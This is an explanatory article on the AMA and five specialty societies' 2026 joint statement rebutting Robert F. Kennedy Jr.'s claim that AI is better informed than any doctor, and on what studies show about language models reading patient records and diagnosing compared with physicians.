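# Physician groups' response to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s claim that AI is better informed than doctors

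## Kennedy's remarks and the physicians' statement

On September 29, 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US secretary of health and human services, told an audience in Washington that artificial intelligence (AI) can give a patient a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The next day, the American Medical Association (AMA) and five medical specialty societies said in a joint statement that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and put patients' trust at risk. Patients have traditionally gone to another doctor for a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment plan.

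Kennedy's remark carries weight because he heads the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans and includes the agency that approves drugs and medical devices. The physicians' groups represent a profession that already uses AI heavily. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Medical Economics*, describes a survey of nearly 1,700 physicians that the AMA released in 2026. In that survey, 81% reported using AI professionally, more than double the 2023 rate, and 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopts it.

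Physician groups already had settled positions on AI, and prominent opponents, when Kennedy spoke. In August the AMA published a framework on the physician's role in the age of AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) described it as insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. At the end of that month the American College of Physicians published an ethics paper in which it accepted that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of care, and held that its use must rest on clinical integrity and professionalism (ACP, 2026). The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had gone much further in *JAMA*, the AMA's medical journal, concluding that for the cognitive parts of medicine, care by AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care".

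### The summit

Kennedy made the remarks at the MAHA Summit, a one-day event at the Waldorf Astoria hotel. MAHA stands for "Make America Healthy Again", the political movement that Kennedy leads. MAHA Center, a nonprofit, hosted the event. The organisers state in MAHA Summit's *Agenda & Speakers* (2026) that MAHA Center does not coordinate with any government entity on the event. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the audience came by invitation and that AI companies were among the sponsors.

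On stage with Vice President JD Vance, Kennedy said that a patient's medical record may run to a thousand pages, and "You have six minutes with a doctor today." He argued that a doctor cannot review the record in that time but AI can, and then made the remark about a better-informed second opinion. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a hostile commentary by Defend Public Health, a group of Kennedy's critics, quotes him and links to the video of the event, but its quotation omits some words between the part about the record and the part about the second opinion. Littrell, who is not writing as an opponent, reports the same remarks and presents short appointments and long records as the basis of Kennedy's case.

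The argument first compares AI with one hurried doctor who has not read the file, then with every doctor in the country, including a specialist who has spent an hour reading all of it. A shortage of time supports the first comparison better than the second.

According to Defend Public Health, Kennedy also told Vance that HHS wants Americans to have their full medical record on their phones and to use AI to synthesise it. Perrone quotes him as saying that patients could then "fact check their own medical advice", which would free them from what Kennedy called "medical tyranny". An HHS spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, described the aim more mildly when Perrone reported critics' objections a week later. She said people would use AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence "and make better decisions with their doctors", and that the technology would give doctors more time for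 patients.

Kennedy recounted a recent meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. According to Kennedy, Altman said that it is malpractice, meaning professional negligence that injures a patient, for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe "without at least checking AI". Because this is Kennedy's account of a private conversation, it is stronger evidence of what he chose to tell the audience than of what Altman said. The published versions also differ on the verb. Littrell's paraphrase is that this "would now be" malpractice, which describes the current situation, while Defend Public Health's is that it "should be", which is a proposal.

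The other remark is first-hand. Littrell reported that earlier in the day Felipe Millon, who heads OpenAI's Government Go to Market division, told the audience that it is "medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today". Millon asks for more than Altman does, since a second opinion is a full assessment and a check may be a quick query. Taken literally, both remarks are about legal liability, though the speakers may have meant them mainly as praise for the technology.

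### The joint statement

Six organisations signed the reply. Littrell counts them among the largest physician organisations in the country:

- **The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP)** represents doctors who treat patients of all ages, usually as their first point of contact. In a letter to a congressional subcommittee, AAFP (2025) put its membership at more than 128,300 family physicians and medical students.
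- **The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP)** represents doctors who treat children.
- **The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG)** represents specialists in pregnancy, childbirth and women's reproductive health.
- **The American College of Physicians (ACP)** represents internists, who treat adults mainly without surgery.
- **The American College of Surgeons (ACS)** represents surgeons.
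- **The American Medical Association (AMA)** takes in physicians of every kind, and AMA describes itself as convening more than 190 state and specialty societies.

Family physicians, paediatricians and internists provide much of the routine office care Kennedy had in mind when he spoke of six-minute visits, so his complaint about hurried doctors applied largely to these groups' members.

Littrell dates the statement to September 30, the day after the summit, but the college's own copy, ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), is dated October 1 and has an introductory line saying the groups issued it "today". A September 30 release that ACP posted the next day would account for both dates, and the order of events is the same either way. Most of the coverage came in early October. Littrell's article appeared on October 1. On October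 2, Landi (2026) covered the dispute for the trade publication *Fierce Healthcare*, alongside a McKinsey report from the same week on how much outpatient care AI can already perform. Perrone's article followed on October 6.

The groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, and to suggestions that nobody can trust physicians to make clinical decisions unless they consult AI first. Such claims, they wrote, "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". The first objection closely matches Kennedy's remark at the summit that AI is better informed, and the second closely matches his remarks about malpractice. But the groups worded the first objection with some caution. Kennedy had said that AI has time to read what the doctor does not, not that it is *inherently* better informed. Someone could accept that a chatbot with the whole record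 knows more about a patient's history than a doctor who has skimmed it, and still agree with the groups that AI is not inherently better informed.

The physician groups also objected that Kennedy's claim lowers trust in doctors. A true claim can lower trust too, so this objection doesn't show that his claim is false. If AI really were better informed, patients might trust their doctors less because they had learned something. The groups also had to argue that doctors deserve that trust, and they did so by describing what doctors do.

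The groups wrote that physicians "evaluate patients in context", drawing on years of training and experience. They said physicians ask questions, understand each patient's needs and circumstances, exercise professional judgement, and take responsibility for the care they provide. Little of this concerns how much information a doctor holds, so the groups were in effect using a different basis for comparison from Kennedy's. Asking questions gets information that no record contains yet, judgement is a way of using information, and responsibility concerns who answers for the result.

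The groups wrote that physicians have long embraced technologies that improve care, and that AI has "tremendous potential to provide new tools and insights". They asked that patient safety, physician expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" guide how developers build these tools and how people use them. "Pitting physicians against technology", or suggesting that AI should replace physicians' expertise, does not help, they added. Their last request was to "move carefully" and "get this right". These principles are general enough that people who disagree about every practical question in medical AI could accept most of them.

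The groups named no one, but Landi's article presented the dispute as a backlash against Kennedy, and the timing strongly supports that reading. Without a name, the statement also applies to Millon, Altman and anyone else who makes similar claims. The omission also spared the groups a direct quarrel with the secretary whose department pays many of their members.

The physician groups neither disputed nor conceded that AI can outscore doctors on written test cases, which describe a patient with the relevant facts already gathered. This is a gap in their reply because, as Perrone noted, several recent studies had found that AI alone did better than doctors on such cases. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, had responded to that evidence in *Wired*, where he criticised the *JAMA* paper, saying that some of the studies it drew on were simulations and not blinded experiments. Whyte also said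 that the AMA sees potential in these tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. The groups included his second point in their joint statement, in softer words, but not his first.

### What a medical chatbot is

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate as good. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic offer chatbots for health. Perrone reported that the chatbots' training material includes thousands of peer-reviewed medical papers and professional guidelines, and that they incorporate feedback from doctors. When someone asks a question, the model composes a reply piece by piece, using patterns learned in training and any text it has received in the conversation. Some chatbots also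 search the web or a medical library before they reply. The chatbot does not examine the patient, so all its information about that person comes from what a person or a device has supplied.

The model receives the patient's record after training. A patient can download the record from a hospital's website and upload it to the chatbot or, where the service allows this, let the chatbot fetch it. Software converts the file to text and passes it to the model with the question. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the software may first search a very long record and pass on only the passages that look relevant. The record then shapes the answers in that conversation without retraining the model. A rough calculation supports Kennedy's point about volume. At 300 to 500 words a page, a thousand pages contain 300,000 to 500,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a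 minute 20 to 33 hours. In six minutes, that person would read three to five pages. A model can process such a file far faster, but the file gives it no information about symptoms that nobody wrote down, and if the software's search misses an important page, the answer will lack that page's information.

The AMA calls the technology "augmented intelligence". *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, by Robeznieks, explains that the AMA chose the term deliberately. The AMA's *4 crucial things for Capitol Hill to consider as health AI evolves* says the term is meant to stress that the technology should enhance human intelligence, not replace it. The same article says physicians must review and validate what AI produces, and that their expertise "cannot be substituted". Similarly, ACP policy quoted by Medical Economics says AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning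 of physicians and other clinicians. Both "augmented intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" shorten to "AI", which can mislead readers of the joint statement, since it uses the full term in the title and the abbreviation in the text. The AMA's term also carries a policy position. It fits a language model that a doctor uses to check a prescription, but fits the same model poorly when a patient acts on its advice at home without seeing anyone.

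### Five separate claims

People on both sides moved quickly between claims that need different evidence. At least five were in play.

| Claim | Who asserted it | What the six groups said |
|---|---|---|
| AI knows more than doctors | Kennedy, first-hand | They objected to calling AI inherently better informed |
| AI decides better than doctors | Emanuel and Khosla, for cognitive work | They described physicians' judgement and made no comparison of results |
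| Patients should consult AI | Kennedy and the HHS spokesperson | Neither of their two main objections addresses it |
| Doctors must consult AI | Millon, first-hand; Altman, by Kennedy's account | They objected to the idea that doctors cannot be trusted without it |
| AI can replace doctors | Emanuel and Khosla come closest, for cognitive work | They objected to the suggestion that AI should replace physicians' expertise |

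Kennedy's central sentence belongs in the first row because "better informed" describes what an adviser has read or knows. Many listeners will have heard the second row's claim, about judgement, because people usually want a second opinion in the hope of a better decision, and a remark about information is easily heard that way when it is attached to the words "second opinion". Kennedy did not argue for the claim about judgement in the passage about the thousand-page record.

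Kennedy also did not say at the summit that AI can replace doctors, and the policy as Hilliard described it retains them. Altman's remark, as Kennedy retold it, also involves a doctor, whose diagnoses and prescriptions AI is supposed to check. On the question of replacement, the groups were responding to a wider debate than the one at the summit.

The claims can also conflict. If Emanuel and Khosla are right that AI alone does better than a doctor working with AI, requiring doctors to consult AI could still improve on doctors working without it, but it would not give patients the best care available, and Millon's remark would be too modest. If they are wrong, and doctors add something the model lacks, the case for requiring doctors to consult AI may be stronger and the case for replacing them weaker. Emanuel himself has a high opinion of medical AI but a low one of Kennedy's argument for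 it. "He obviously doesn't understand how AI works," Emanuel told Perrone, arguing that chatbots pass on the expertise of the medical profession that Kennedy wants them to check.

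## What it means to be better informed than a doctor

Anyone who advises a patient can draw on three kinds of information. Medical knowledge is what holds for patients in general, such as which diseases cause a symptom, what a drug does, and what current guidelines recommend. Record knowledge is what is in the patient's file, such as past diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, and letters from specialists. Unrecorded knowledge is anything else about the patient that bears on the decision, such as what a doctor feels when pressing on the abdomen, how breathless the patient is after walking in from the waiting room, who is at home to help, and which outcome the patient fears most.

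An adviser can be well ahead on one kind and behind on another, so nobody can test the phrase "better informed" without saying which kind it refers to. Kennedy's argument at the summit was about record knowledge. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A patient's record may be a thousand pages long.
2. A visit to the doctor lasts six minutes.
3. So the doctor cannot read the record.
4. AI can read it.
5. So AI is better informed than any doctor in the country.

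The argument has another weak point besides generalizing from one hurried doctor to every doctor. Its first four steps concern only the record, but its conclusion also covers medical knowledge and unrecorded knowledge.

### How long records and visits are

Some records do run to a thousand pages, or about 300,000 words at 300 words a page. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the words in every note available to doctors when adults arrived at two emergency departments of a Wisconsin health system. In 2022 the median patient had 359 notes containing 58,662 words, or about 200 pages, up from 1,735 words in 2006, when the system first went electronic. Of the most recent records, 19% were longer than *Moby-Dick* (206,052 words) and 4% were longer than *War and Peace* (561,304 words). A thousand-page record falls between the two, so between 4% and 19% of patients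 had a record at least that long. The count left out laboratory and X-ray reports and anything from other health systems, so the full files were longer.

Much of that text is repetition. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article on neurology notes, cites a study of more than 26,000 physician notes in which physicians typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere in the record and imported 35% from its other sections. At that share, a thousand-page file would contain 54,000 freshly typed words, which would take under four hours to read, compared with 20 for the whole file. But a reader first has to find the new text and work out which of several copies is current.

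Kennedy's figure of six minutes for a visit is too low. In *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023) used software time stamps to measure 8.1 million visits to American primary care doctors in 2017. The median doctor spent an average of 18.9 minutes with each patient, and the quickest quarter of doctors averaged 14.1 minutes or less. *Measuring primary care exam length using electronic health record* analyzed 21 million visits, also from 2017, and found a mean of 18.0 minutes with a standard deviation of 13.5. With that much variation, some visits will have lasted six minutes, but the average was about three times as long.

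A doctor has closer to six minutes for the record. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers watched 211 visits at the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for former soldiers. In-person visits averaged 23.9 minutes, and clinicians spent 35% of that, or about eight minutes, working in the record, which included writing in it. Doctors also read records before and after visits. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, physicians spent 1.1 hours reviewing charts for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, which is under three minutes a patient if appointments last 20 minutes. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite a different analysis, of 100 million encounters, that put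 the figure at just over five minutes.

The third step therefore still holds after the correction to the second. A doctor who spent an entire 18-minute visit reading would cover 15 pages. Even the median Wisconsin record would take nearly four hours to read.

However, doctors rarely try to read a patient's whole record. They look for the last discharge summary, the medication list and the specialist's letter, and a family doctor who has treated someone for ten years wrote many of the notes. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians took an average of 24 minutes to review each complex patient's chart, much longer than a normal working day allows but much less than reading the whole file would take. Whether AI ends up better informed about the record than the doctor therefore depends on how much information each gets from it, and the number of pages each has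 gone through is a poor guide to that.

### What a language model does with a long record

Software first splits the text of the record into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. The model calculates how strongly each token in the window bears on every other token, and it uses the result to choose each next token of its answer. It has no separate step to check that each fact has reached the answer.

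The Wisconsin notes came to about 1.7 tokens a word, so a thousand pages would need roughly 500,000 tokens. That is more than the 400,000-token context window Kahl and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but well within the 10 million they give for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The tool they tested, built by the records company Epic on a 2023 model, had room for 8,192 tokens including its own answer, or about 16 pages. A patient who uploads a file to a chatbot usually can't tell whether all of it fits.

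A model's accuracy can fall sharply when a patient's record is longer than the input the model supports. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest. Another model, Llama-Poro-2-70B, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its input limit. The short and long records also came from different patients and had different questions, but that can hardly explain a drop this large.

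Besides searching the record for relevant passages, developers can get around the limit by giving the model only the most recent notes, but this leaves out the older ones. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatEHR, a system that staff at Stanford's hospitals use, splits an oversized record into chunks and processes them in parallel. Two facts that matter only in combination may then end up in different chunks.

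### How much of the record reaches the answer

The most informative test comes from Stanford. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used the records of 68 patients, with a median of 400 notes each, to build a set of questions that a doctor admitting each patient to hospital would want answered. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them, leaving 508 questions. The researchers then gave the questions to nine models and counted how many of the facts in each reference answer appeared in the model's reply.

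Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 78% of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. All three now have successors. Scores dropped by about 12 percentage points when a question required combining several encounters, and by 16 when the evidence was far back in the file and the model received only the most recent notes that fit in its context window. Searching the record instead of loading recent notes mostly fixed the problem with old evidence but didn't help with questions that spanned several encounters.

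When asked about earlier attacks of pancreatitis in a patient with upper abdominal pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two alcohol-related attacks, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two later admissions at which lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Everything in the answer was true, but a doctor relying on it would have leaned too far towards diagnosing pancreatitis again. Models also misplaced facts. When asked about a patient's latest urinary infection, one model merged separate admissions and missed the culture report identifying the bacterium.

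Invented facts were much rarer than omissions: in a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the statements in the models' replies. The shortfall in recall is somewhat smaller than it looks, because physicians can reasonably differ over what an answer should include. When Cahoon and colleagues allowed several valid reference answers and scored each reply against the most favourable one, average recall rose by 12 points. Their scoring weights trivial and vital facts equally, so 78% recall could reflect harmless or dangerous omissions.

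Summarizing a patient's record is harder for a model than answering a question about it, because nobody has told the model which facts matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays with the help of a program that flags possible omissions, and both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of them. During a ten-week pilot at Stanford, physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations, or statements with no basis in the record. The physicians judged that most of the summaries could do no harm even if left unedited. Omissions also drew more complaints than errors when Kahl and colleagues studied Epic's older tool. Ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries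 included 46 complaints of missing information and five of invented or wrong information. In one of those five cases, the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, though a cardiologist had called it severe.

Shah and colleagues estimated that the average ChatEHR summary contains 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. They counted errors per summary, while Cahoon and colleagues counted them per statement, so Shah's figures are not necessarily worse. A long summary may contain dozens of statements, so a system can get nearly every statement right and still make an error in most of its summaries.

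Omissions are more troublesome than false statements for a patient who wants a second opinion, because only someone who already knows the record, or goes back through it, will notice them. The patient can at least check a false statement against the page it supposedly came from.

The models' scores don't show that a doctor would do better. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), two residents, a fellow and a medical student looked up facts such as smoking history in patients' files, which held a median of 279 notes. Working by hand, they took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient and got 68% of the facts right. When they corrected a language model's draft, which linked to its sources, they took 3.6 minutes and got 89% right. The model alone got 69% right on a similar list. The study was small and tested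 data entry rather than care, and its answer key was another clinician's reading of the same files. Still, it provides a human score, and not a high one, to compare with the models' scores.

Kennedy is probably right that the doctor he described is less informed about a patient's record than AI. A doctor with a few minutes to read a thousand pages will miss more than a current model that has the whole file. The evidence doesn't settle whether this holds when the doctor has an hour, or has known the patient for years. Doctors can also use the same software. Shah and colleagues report that 1,075 people at Stanford had trained to use ChatEHR, and the doctors among them no longer fit the description in Kennedy's third step.

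### Medical knowledge and its use

Kennedy's claim is easier to defend if it is about medical knowledge, though he did not make that argument at the summit. Developers train language models on far more medical text than anyone could read, across every specialty. Around the start of 2023, models reached the passing score on questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. A reader of everything the profession has written could know more than any one of its members, even if, as Emanuel objects, AI only aggregates what doctors have published. His objection does count against using AI to overrule the profession as a whole. Hilliard, the HHS spokesperson, told Perrone that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology.

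Models that know the medicine can still misapply it in real cases, which, unlike examination questions, don't supply the relevant facts, leave out most of the irrelevant ones or ask for a single answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. At each of 941 decision points, the model saw only what doctors could have known then. The models' decisions scored between 56.8 and 94.7 out of 100 at diagnosis, but between 8.9 and 56.0 at staging, where a doctor classifies how far the cancer has spread.

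GPT-5.1, the best model overall, scored 90.0 at staging for finding and using the evidence but only 54.2 for the decision itself. The staging rules are published, so they were very likely in the model's training data, yet it often assigned the wrong stage. All 30 models made worse decisions when the researchers asked a broad question instead of a focused one, and patients are likely to ask broad questions.

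Tests also tend to describe the patient in a clinician's language. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold cases in patients' voices, and the models became less accurate. When the models first rewrote the story in neutral form, they kept 96% of the clinical facts from the standard version but only 81% to 84% from the patients' versions, so some of the loss came before any medical reasoning.

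AI very plausibly has broader medical knowledge than any single doctor, but it is much less certain that AI is better informed than a specialist in the specialist's own field. Exam scores cannot settle that question, because a specialist's advantage lies largely in knowing which facts matter in a messy case.

### What no record holds

The physician groups' reply mostly pointed to unrecorded knowledge, the kind a doctor gets by asking questions. Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal *NEJM AI* and expects AI to transform medicine radically, makes a related point in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026). He says that AI cannot recognise the "subtle cues conveyed by posture, body language" and other nonverbal signals. Part of that limit is equipment, and a system with a camera might pick up some of these signals.

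Other facts are unavailable for a different reason. In an invented case, a 74-year-old widower has high blood pressure and a thousand-page medical record. His readings have risen over three visits, although his doctor has raised the doses twice. The record lists three blood pressure drugs, each marked as taken, and the log shows that the pharmacy mailed every refill on time. Anyone who read the full record, or any model that processed it, would reasonably suspect blood pressure that resists treatment and suggest a fourth drug or tests for a hormonal cause.

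The patient's wife used to sort his pills. Since she died in the spring, he has forgotten them on some days. He is ashamed of this, and says yes when the nurse asks whether he takes his medicines. The unopened packets are in a kitchen drawer. If his doctor prescribes a fourth drug and his daughter then starts sorting the pills, his blood pressure could fall far enough to make him faint.

Every entry supports the wrong conclusion, so more careful reading would not have helped. If a note mentions his wife's death, a very good reader might guess at the problem, but someone would still have to ask the patient. A doctor could find out in a minute by telling him to bring in all his packets or by asking how he has managed since the funeral.

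A rushed doctor might never ask, while a chatbot could. Some patients may also tell a machine what they hide from a person, though others leave out important details because they don't realize they are important. Doctors therefore won't always have more unrecorded information than a chatbot, but they have a better opportunity to get it because they can examine the patient. Short visits waste some of that opportunity. Defend Public Health answered Kennedy that "information is only one element of care", but this concedes more than it needs to, because what the widower's doctor learns by asking is also information, and it decides the case.

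Kennedy's claim fails here as he worded it, because "any doctor in the country" includes the doctor who has examined the patient and asked about the pills. An AI that has only the file lacks that doctor's findings until someone provides them.

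## How AI compares with doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions

Both AI and doctors can make bad decisions even when they are well informed. GPT-5.1, for example, often made mistakes when it staged nasopharyngeal cancers. To find out who decides better, researchers have to compare their results on the same patients.

A diagnosis names the cause of a patient's symptoms. A treatment decision, which researchers usually call management, covers the choice of treatment as well as which tests to order and when to see the patient again. Diagnoses are easier to score because a biopsy, a scan or the passage of time often reveals the right answer. Treatment plans can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers can either ask other doctors to rate them or follow the patients and count how many recover. So far they have nearly always asked other doctors.

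### The ladder of evidence

Comparisons of AI alone with doctor alone form a rough ladder, from the most artificial to the closest to ordinary care:

1. Written cases. AI and doctors read a patient's story and give an answer.
2. Actors playing patients. AI and doctors have to ask for the facts, but the person answering has rehearsed the part.
3. Real records judged afterwards. AI and doctors receive what a hospital had on file at some past moment, and graders compare their answers with what turned out to be wrong with the patient.
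4. Live patients. AI and a doctor each assess someone who is ill now.
5. Health outcomes. Researchers assign patients at random to care from AI or from a doctor, and count who gets better and who comes to harm.

Tests on written cases provide weaker evidence than studies with live patients, but they are still useful. They are cheap, dozens of doctors can attempt the same case, and researchers can test a new model within days of its release. A study with live patients takes a year or more, by which time the model is usually out of date.

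### Written cases

The best-known hard diagnostic cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes them with their diagnoses. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. Current language models do far better on cases this difficult than generalist doctors working alone. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of 302.

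Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which GPT-4 by itself scored 92% on six written cases, compared with 74% for doctors using their usual reference sources. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, scored 97% on the same cases. With only six cases, even o1-preview's lead over the doctors could have been due to chance.

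o1-preview improved on GPT-4 much more in treatment decisions than in diagnosis. On five cases about what to do next, o1-preview scored 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using their usual resources. The view that AI is good at diagnosis but mediocre at treatment may come from GPT-4's results.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 NEJM cases into an exercise in which the player, human or AI, must ask for facts that an ordinary written case would provide all at once. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, that model invents a plausible result, because a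 blank would reveal that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis, and software adds up what the tests would have cost.

In Microsoft's own entry, a procedure called MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests to distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

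In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, then confirmed the answer with a test for toxic alcohols, at a total cost of $795. The underlying model had the same medical knowledge both times, so the difference came from the questions it asked and the tests it ordered.

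MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 80% of the cases, and the doctors 19.9%. The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience, and the best of them scored 41%. But Nori and colleagues had barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the published cases and their answers are on the internet. Doctors can normally look things up, and a family doctor would have referred many of these patients to a specialist.

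*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026, in which some doctors could look things up, though all still worked alone. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, says doctors got about 22% of the NEJM cases right without reference material and about 36% with it. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) puts MAI-DxO at 83.2%. Reference material therefore closed roughly a quarter of the doctors' gap with MAI-DxO.

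Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the panel. The panel mainly cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis, from $8,409 to $5,430, which was still more than the $4,725 that the doctors with reference material spent. A version with a budget got 80.9% right for $2,241.

Microsoft's 2025 test could not measure false alarms because, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. This is a bigger weakness than the test's treatment of the doctors. Suspecting a rare disease in everyone can produce a good score on such a test, but in a family doctor's office it would send healthy people for scans and biopsies.

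### Why a written case favours AI

The person who writes up a case has already done much of a doctor's work. 字母榜 describes a case from Microsoft's study in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. With the panel, it linked the gums and teeth to the patient's past stomach surgery and a diet with very little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

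Most medical students could make the diagnosis from a paragraph that mentioned the surgery, the diet and the gums together. At a real appointment, the patient may complain only of the falls, think of the lost teeth as a matter for the dentist, and see no reason to mention diet. Working out which of these facts belong together is most of the diagnosis, and whoever writes up a case has already done it for the reader. The writer also puts the patient's words into medical language, and models are less accurate when they are given the patient's own account.

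A text-only test also leaves out the images, sounds and nonverbal cues that clinicians use, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

Microsoft's exercise partly answers the objection because the AI has to decide what to ask. But the answers come immediately, in clinical language, from a model that has the whole case file. The exercise includes no patients who might give inaccurate answers, like the widower who tells the nurse that he takes his pills.

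Defenders of AI can reply, largely correctly, that researchers now also test it on raw hospital records and have it take patients' histories itself. AI does well on these tests too, though its lead over doctors is smaller.

### Real records from an emergency department

The best test using patient records is part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues. They randomly selected 79 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They extracted each patient's record as it stood at three points: after triage (when a nurse decides how urgently someone needs care), after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from AI,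 and when asked to guess, they usually said they couldn't tell.

| Share of lists with the right or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 was ahead of the better doctor by nine patients at triage and three on admission. *Science* published the study in April 2026, and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported similar final figures, 67% for AI and 55% for physicians. John Whyte's complaint that some of the evidence for AI came from simulations rather than blinded experiments applies to Microsoft's exercise but not to this study.

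Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* quotes an interview in which Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said, "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." Nobody had tidied the data into a story, but o1 was still giving a second opinion on facts that professionals had collected. The triage record already contained a nurse's notes and a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included an emergency doctor's examination and reasoning. A chatbot gets similar material when a patient uploads a hospital record, but not when a patient types in symptoms at home.

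The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because every patient was ill enough to be admitted to the hospital. The two doctors were internists, not emergency physicians, and they could not see or question the patients. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs care first, who can go home and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease may matter less.

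Microsoft's 2026 paper includes a larger set of real patients, 325 emergency admissions converted into the same question-and-answer exercise. ICT&health reports diagnostic accuracy of 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for generalist doctors. Compared with the NEJM cases, the AI's accuracy was about the same and the doctors' was ten points higher.

### Taking the history, with actors and with patients

An AI that takes a medical history has to get the facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter. In one set of simulated patient exams that Medical Economics describes, graders gave favourable ratings to 97% of the AI's efforts to draw out the patient's complaint and 85% of its medical histories, compared with 50% for doctors on both measures.

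Google has done much of the research that uses actors as patients, testing AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text. In several of these studies, AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors. But the doctors also had to interview the actors by text, which, unlike chatbots, they very rarely do.

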